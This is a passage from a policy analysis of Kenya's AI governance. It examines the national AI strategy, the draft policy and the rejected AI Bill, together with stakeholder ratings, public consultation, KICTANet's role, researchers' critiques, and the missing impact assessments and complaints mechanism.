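| Standing Cabinet Committee on AI | Coordinates policy across government | Created in June 2026 |
| National steering committee and AI council | Set direction and coordinate the work | Proposed in the draft policy |
| Kenya AI Safety Institute | Tests and assesses AI systems | Proposed in the draft policy |
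| AI Commissioner and advisory committee | Enforce the AI Bill and advise on it | Proposed in the Bill, which a Senate committee rejected |

The ministry and Nyamu were effectively planning rival systems. According to Kambua, the draft policy promises an AI governance act to establish the council but does not acknowledge the similar Bill already before the Senate. CIPESA doubts that the council would be independent enough, and wants it to have explicit powers to audit AI systems, enforce the rules and report directly to Parliament.

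### Too few rules, or too many?

In *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, Gichana (2026) makes the strongest case against early regulation, arguing that compliance could stifle new firms and that a commissioner would duplicate the work of existing regulators. The United Kingdom, for example, leaves AI to each sector's regulators, and Gichana believes the Central Bank's guidelines already cover new technology in Kenyan banking.

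Much of the disagreement is about whether existing regulators adequately cover AI. Latif's analysis is more convincing on lending because it identifies a specific decision that affects borrowers and a specific rule that fails to govern it. Gichana's warning about costs is plausible, especially given how broad the high-risk class is, but Gichana doesn't estimate what compliance would cost a Kenyan startup.

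The two criticisms are compatible. Small firms have most to fear from criminal penalties and from rules that treat whole sectors as high-risk. The harms Latif describes come largely from decisions about credit, jobs, health and public services, often made by organisations that have the resources to explain their decisions. A narrower law could start with banks, large lenders and public bodies, give people a right to compensation, and exempt small developers from most of the paperwork. The committee was probably right to reject this Bill, but its advice to wait for the policy leaves even the clearest gaps in the law unfilled. After the policy, the ministry would still have to draft an act, get it through Parliament and write regulations.

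The government seems divided over how fast to move. In July 2026, Raymond Omollo, the Principal Secretary for internal security, warned that AI could help manipulate public opinion before the coming general election. *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, 2026) sums up the government's position as choosing not to wait for a crisis before regulating. On 4 December, *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* (Whitehead, 2026) reported another proposal, from a government technical committee.

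*A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (Muchiri, July 2025), published by the University of Cape Town's intellectual property chair, is more favourable to the ministry's gradual approach. Muchiri praises the strategy as an adaptable model of governance and approves of its vision, guiding principles and public consultation, but warns that the lack of responsive regulation is holding back AI adoption in Kenya. On this view, clear rules could help the industry, whereas the Senate committee fears they could harm it.

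Muchiri mainly objects to who gets to make the rules. In Muchiri's view, the strategy treats local communities as sources of data, checkers of systems and passive consumers, although they create and look after the languages and knowledge that Kenyan AI needs. It relies on intellectual property law and ignores the customary laws through which communities govern shared knowledge. In one case Muchiri cites, exclusive rights over a compilation of African languages restricted further linguistic research. The draft policy promises to protect language resources and traditional knowledge, but Issaias and Khaoma list that protection under intellectual property and data governance and mention no role for customary law in their briefing.

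## Does the strategy protect rights and give the public a say?

Kenyans had several chances to comment on the AI strategy, but the strategy gives them little power over how the government carries it out. Its two main safeguards for individuals are ethical impact assessments for government AI and a way to complain about harm. In December 2026, there was no public sign that they were in place.

### Who counted as a stakeholder

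In the strategy, Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy sorted people and organisations into eight groups. It rated each group's interest and influence as high or low, then recommended how closely to involve that group.

| Group | Examples | Interest | Influence | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Startup and telecoms associations, consultancies | High | High | Must be involved |
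| Researchers | Universities, Microsoft's research institute | High | High | Must be involved |
| Investors | Venture capital firms, foreign donors | High | High | Must be involved |
| Customers | Citizens, business associations, ministries | High | Low | Involved periodically |
| Infrastructure providers | Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the ministry itself | High | Low | Involved periodically |
| Communities | KICTANet, the Law Society of Kenya, the National Assembly, the African Union | Low | High | Keep informed |
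| Regulatory agencies | The data protection regulator, the ombudsman, the Central Bank | Low | High | Keep informed |
| Media and advertising | The Media Council, the Editors Guild | Low | Low | Inform periodically |

A chart beside the table defines "interest" as a group's right to expect the strategy to meet its needs, and "influence" as the ability to reward or sanction the strategy. A low rating for interest therefore doesn't mean that KICTANet or the regulator cared little about AI. The rating makes some sense for a regulator, whose job is to apply the law rather than to benefit from a plan, but much less for the group called "communities", which includes no local communities.

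The table was also put together too carelessly to be treated as a deliberate decision to sideline anyone. The chart has customers and infrastructure providers in place of communities and regulators, although the text below it names communities and regulators among the groups the ministry prioritised. The ministry rated its own influence over the strategy as low. Two of the "communities" are called Conferences of the Parties, probably a wrong expansion of "CoP", short for community of practice.

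Participation did not strictly follow the ratings either. The Kenya Bureau of Standards is in the same low-interest group as the data protection regulator, yet one of its staff sat on the working group. The strategy's list of contributors includes neither the data protection regulator nor KICTANet. They may still have given interviews, because the ministry thanks interviewees without naming them.

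Since then, the data protection regulator has drafted guidance notes on AI and emerging technologies, so its role goes beyond being kept informed. CIPESA, the regional digital policy group, found that the draft leaves out the constitutional article protecting people with disabilities and doesn't refer to the regulator's own 2025 guidance on children's data.

### What people asked for

The consultations were broader than they appear in the table. Nine organisations, including United Disabled Persons of Kenya and the Data Privacy and Governance Society, convened the town halls. However, the ministry describes the sessions as meetings with technology and innovation communities in county hubs, so the participants probably knew more about technology than most Kenyans.

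Many of the requests concerned accountability. Most survey respondents wanted AI decisions to be transparent and algorithms to be open to public scrutiny. There was also strong demand for independent bodies to oversee AI, evaluate projects and regularly assess their effects. Interviewees wanted it to be clear who is responsible when an AI system makes a decision. However, some focus group participants warned that too much regulation could hurt small firms.

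The strategy meets these requests only in part:

- **Independent oversight:** The closest project is the AI risk and safety institute, but the strategy doesn't say whether it would be independent of the ministry.
- **Public scrutiny:** The ministry promises a public collection of "ethical AI use-cases" and good practice. This would show people the government's best examples, not the systems they might want to question.
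- **Impact assessments:** The promised assessments cover AI in the public sector, so they would not reach a private lender or employer.
- **Disability:** Town hall participants wanted AI systems that everyone can use. The final strategy promises a framework for including people with disabilities, and would measure their share of the people working in AI.

One flagship project is to involve the public, developers and consumers more in AI policymaking. Its expected outcome is "enhanced public support and buy-in", and its indicator is the number of government AI programmes that seek such buy-in. The ministry could report success after a publicity campaign, even if nobody outside government had influenced a decision. A better indicator would count the proposals officials received, accepted and rejected, and include the reasons for their decisions.

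The ministry calls its approach participatory and says participants at its two validation workshops largely agreed with the strategy. It also defends the process behind the 2026 draft policy. Its *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the constitutional duty to involve the public and notes that a committee drawn from several sectors developed the text. Capital FM reported William Kabogo as saying that ideas from the consultation would influence how Kenya develops, governs and uses AI. This promise is hard to test because there is no public record of the ministry's replies to comments on either document.

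### What KICTANet has asked for

There is no public record of a formal KICTANet submission on the strategy, the AI Bill or the draft policy, so it is impossible to say which of its demands the government accepted.

In January 2025, KICTANet, which called itself "a key stakeholder", asked its members to comment on the draft strategy using a template from the ministry. Members could propose new wording for any objective, project or indicator, with a justification. KICTANet planned to compile the comments and send them to the ministry. Individual members' replies on its mailing list do not represent the organisation's position.

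The draft that KICTANet circulated planned an awareness campaign on "AI rights" but had no project to define them. The final strategy promises to define them, but even this change can't be credited to KICTANet, because the ministry could have noticed the gap on its own.

In April 2025, KICTANet sent the government a memorandum on a related plan, the draft national cybersecurity strategy. It argued that Kenya relies too heavily on criminal law and neglects prevention, resilience and measures that protect rights (Sama, 2025, *KICTANet Pushes for Changes to Kenya’s Draft Cybersecurity Strategy*). The AI Bill's prison terms raise a similar problem, but the memorandum does not show what KICTANet thinks of the Bill.

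By then, KICTANet was moving from commenting on AI policy to helping write it. In June 2025, it signed an agreement with the technology companies MindHYVE.ai and DV8 Infosystems to develop a national AI policy, according to HapaKenya's *KICTANet, MindHYVE.ai & DV8 Infosystems to develop Kenya’s AI policy* (2025). The three would "refine and enhance" the strategy, find ways to include underrepresented people, and give the government a policy ready to publish. The ministry started its own drafting process five months later. iAfrica describes KICTANet as the "lead implementing partner" in that process, which the British High Commission supports.

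The strategy's table recommended that KICTANet be "kept informed", and this gives it a much larger role. But it also removes an outside critic, and Kenya has few other networks with KICTANet's reach on technology policy. The agreement with the companies raises a separate conflict of interest, because firms that sell AI would benefit from lenient rules. It is unclear whether any of their work reached the 2026 draft.

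Orembo (2026) notes in *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* that the AI Bill reached the Senate while the ministry and KICTANet were still leading their consultations. The Senate's ICT committee then held its own call for public comments, which closed in early May. People who wanted a say had to follow two processes that could produce conflicting rules.

### What researchers credit and question

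CIPIT's assessment, written soon after the launch, is largely favourable. CIPIT calls the consultations extensive and credits the ministry with explicitly addressing citizens' concerns about jobs, ethics, human rights and weak regulation. It also approves of the strategy's emphasis on Kenyan values, local languages and indigenous knowledge, and finds the strategy fits well with the African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy.

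Two CIPIT staff members helped produce the strategy, and the centre singles out its own researchers' work for praise, calling the introduction of their stakeholder framework "critical". The framework, from the CIPIT paper *Framing AI through an African Lens*, is meant to expose differences in power. It groups people by the claims they can make on AI: fair economic opportunity, political equality and authenticity.

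The ministry's table fits poorly with that aim. Sorting groups by influence helps officials see who could help or obstruct their plan, but a rights-based framework should identify who is owed a say. The table lists donors and venture capitalists among those who "must be involved", while citizens are involved periodically because their influence is rated low. CIPIT's assessment doesn't discuss these ratings. It mostly explains what the strategy promises, which was reasonable so soon after the launch, but it offers no evidence that the safeguards would work.

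Research ICT Africa, a digital policy think tank in Cape Town, gives a more critical analysis. It isn't a complete outsider either, because one of its researchers, Diana Nyakundi, sat in the working group. In *Decoding Kenya’s National AI Strategy through a Just AI lens*, Akello and Chetty use the think tank's "Just AI Framework of Inquiry" to compare the strategy with principles of human rights, democratic governance and sustainability. They credit the strategy with including human rights protections and environmental commitments, but identify four areas where it should go further. The strategy's text largely supports these criticisms.

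The first is the fair distribution of AI's benefits. The January draft listed "demonstrated tangible benefits of AI solutions for all Kenyans" as an outcome. In the final text, the ministry replaced this with greater participation by marginalised groups in the AI sector, measured partly by the percentage of women and people with disabilities. Those figures are useful and easier to collect, but they would not show whether a farmer in a remote county got better advice, or whether most of the gains went to firms in Nairobi.

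Akello and Chetty also want collective data rights, which belong to a group rather than one person. The strategy defines data privacy as an individual's right to control personal information. That definition does little to protect speakers of a small language whose recordings a company uses to train a model. If the company removes the speakers' names, the recordings may no longer count as personal data, and the community would have no obvious way to object or share in the profits. The draft's data projects emphasise keeping data in Kenya and regulating access to it, which could strengthen the state's control over data without giving communities more control.

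None of the strategy's governance projects requires the ministry to report to Parliament, and the stakeholder table lists the National Assembly among the groups to "keep informed". Kihaki reported a call for accountability, protection of citizens' rights and closer parliamentary scrutiny of the government's push for AI in *MPs challenged to push for stronger oversight*. Parliament can still question ministers and refuse to fund projects, but the strategy's indicators are vague and give MPs little to check.

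The fourth gap is ecological accountability. The ministry acknowledges that large language models and data centres use a lot of energy and could have long-term effects on Kenya's natural resources. The draft's main response was to review the power supply and increase the share of green energy in data centres. The green share is a weak measure on its own, because it can rise while total electricity use grows much faster. It also doesn't cover water use or electronic waste, which matter for a plan that includes three data centres and a chip factory.

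### Do the safeguards exist?

The strategy promises a mandatory ethical impact assessment for public-sector AI. This would make officials consider possible harms before using a system to decide, for example, who receives a benefit. There is no public record of an official assessment form, a responsible agency or a completed assessment. The draft policy and the AI Bill both include impact assessments, but neither is in force.

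The Data Protection Act is a partial substitute. It requires public bodies, as well as companies, to carry out an assessment when their use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. It would not cover every harm from government AI, such as money being wrongly directed away from a district by a system that uses only aggregate statistics.

The promised complaints mechanism does not appear to exist yet either. The strategy suggests that the ombudsman could host it. The ombudsman, KICTANet and CIPIT are all listed as supporting institutions for a Kenyan commitment on AI under the Open Government Partnership, an international scheme in which governments promise to be more transparent. The commitment could lead to a complaints service, but being listed does not give the ombudsman staff who can examine an algorithm.

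Until then, people can complain to the data protection regulator about misuse of their data, or to the ombudsman about unfair treatment by a public body. Someone harmed by an AI system may not know which to choose, or even that software was involved.

The government says its policy will fill these gaps. At the workshop that opened the drafting process, Emmanuel Kata, the ministry's secretary for cybersecurity, presented the policy as a way to empower citizens and make growth more inclusive, TechAfrica News reported. CIPIT's *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem* gives the gradual approach some support by questioning whether Kenya's AI sector is mature enough for binding law. That concern is reasonable when applied to rules for startups, but it is a weaker reason to delay impact assessments for the government's own systems, since the government could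 order its ministries to carry them out without an AI act.

The AI Bill would have given people some of the missing rights, but it also carried risks. According to iAfrica, people could have demanded human review of automated decisions about jobs, loans, welfare and insurance. The Bill would also have made it a crime to use AI to produce misleading or harmful content, punishable by up to two years in prison. This offence is so broad that it could cover political satire as well as deliberate deception. Amnesty International Kenya and Watoto Watch Network's *AI Bill- Child Online Protection Memorandum* (2026) criticised the Bill for having no provisions to protect children from AI's specific harms.

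### The High Court petition and the monitoring request

On 6 February 2026, the High Court issued an order in response to an urgent petition, according to iAfrica. The petitioner argued that Kenya's lack of protections against high-risk AI endangers its people's rights, including those to privacy and equality.

iAfrica does not name the petitioner or explain what the court ordered, and there is no public record of the government's reply. The order may have been purely procedural, because a Kenyan judge's first order on an urgent petition often just sets dates for replies and a hearing. It is not evidence that the court found the government at fault. The AI Bill was published 13 days later, but there is no sign that the petition prompted it.

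If the petition succeeds, it could matter more than any of the strategy's promises. Nobody can sue the ministry simply for missing a policy target, but a court that finds the state has violated the Constitution can order it to act.

A reported request in May 2026 for Sh2.7 billion for AI tools, including social media monitoring, may also test the safeguards. The report is unconfirmed, and it is unclear which agency wanted the money, why the government wanted the tools, what legal basis the request had, or whether anyone approved it. Raymond Omollo's warning about AI and election manipulation suggests one possible motive, but it came two months later and cannot be treated as the government's justification.

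Such a purchase would need close scrutiny because, in the strategy, the ministry lists surveillance among Kenyans' main concerns about AI, yet makes security a priority sector for AI without naming any use cases. Software that looks for coordinated fake accounts could help protect an election, but it could also identify government critics. An impact assessment would need to establish who can search the data, how long they can keep it, and who checks their work.
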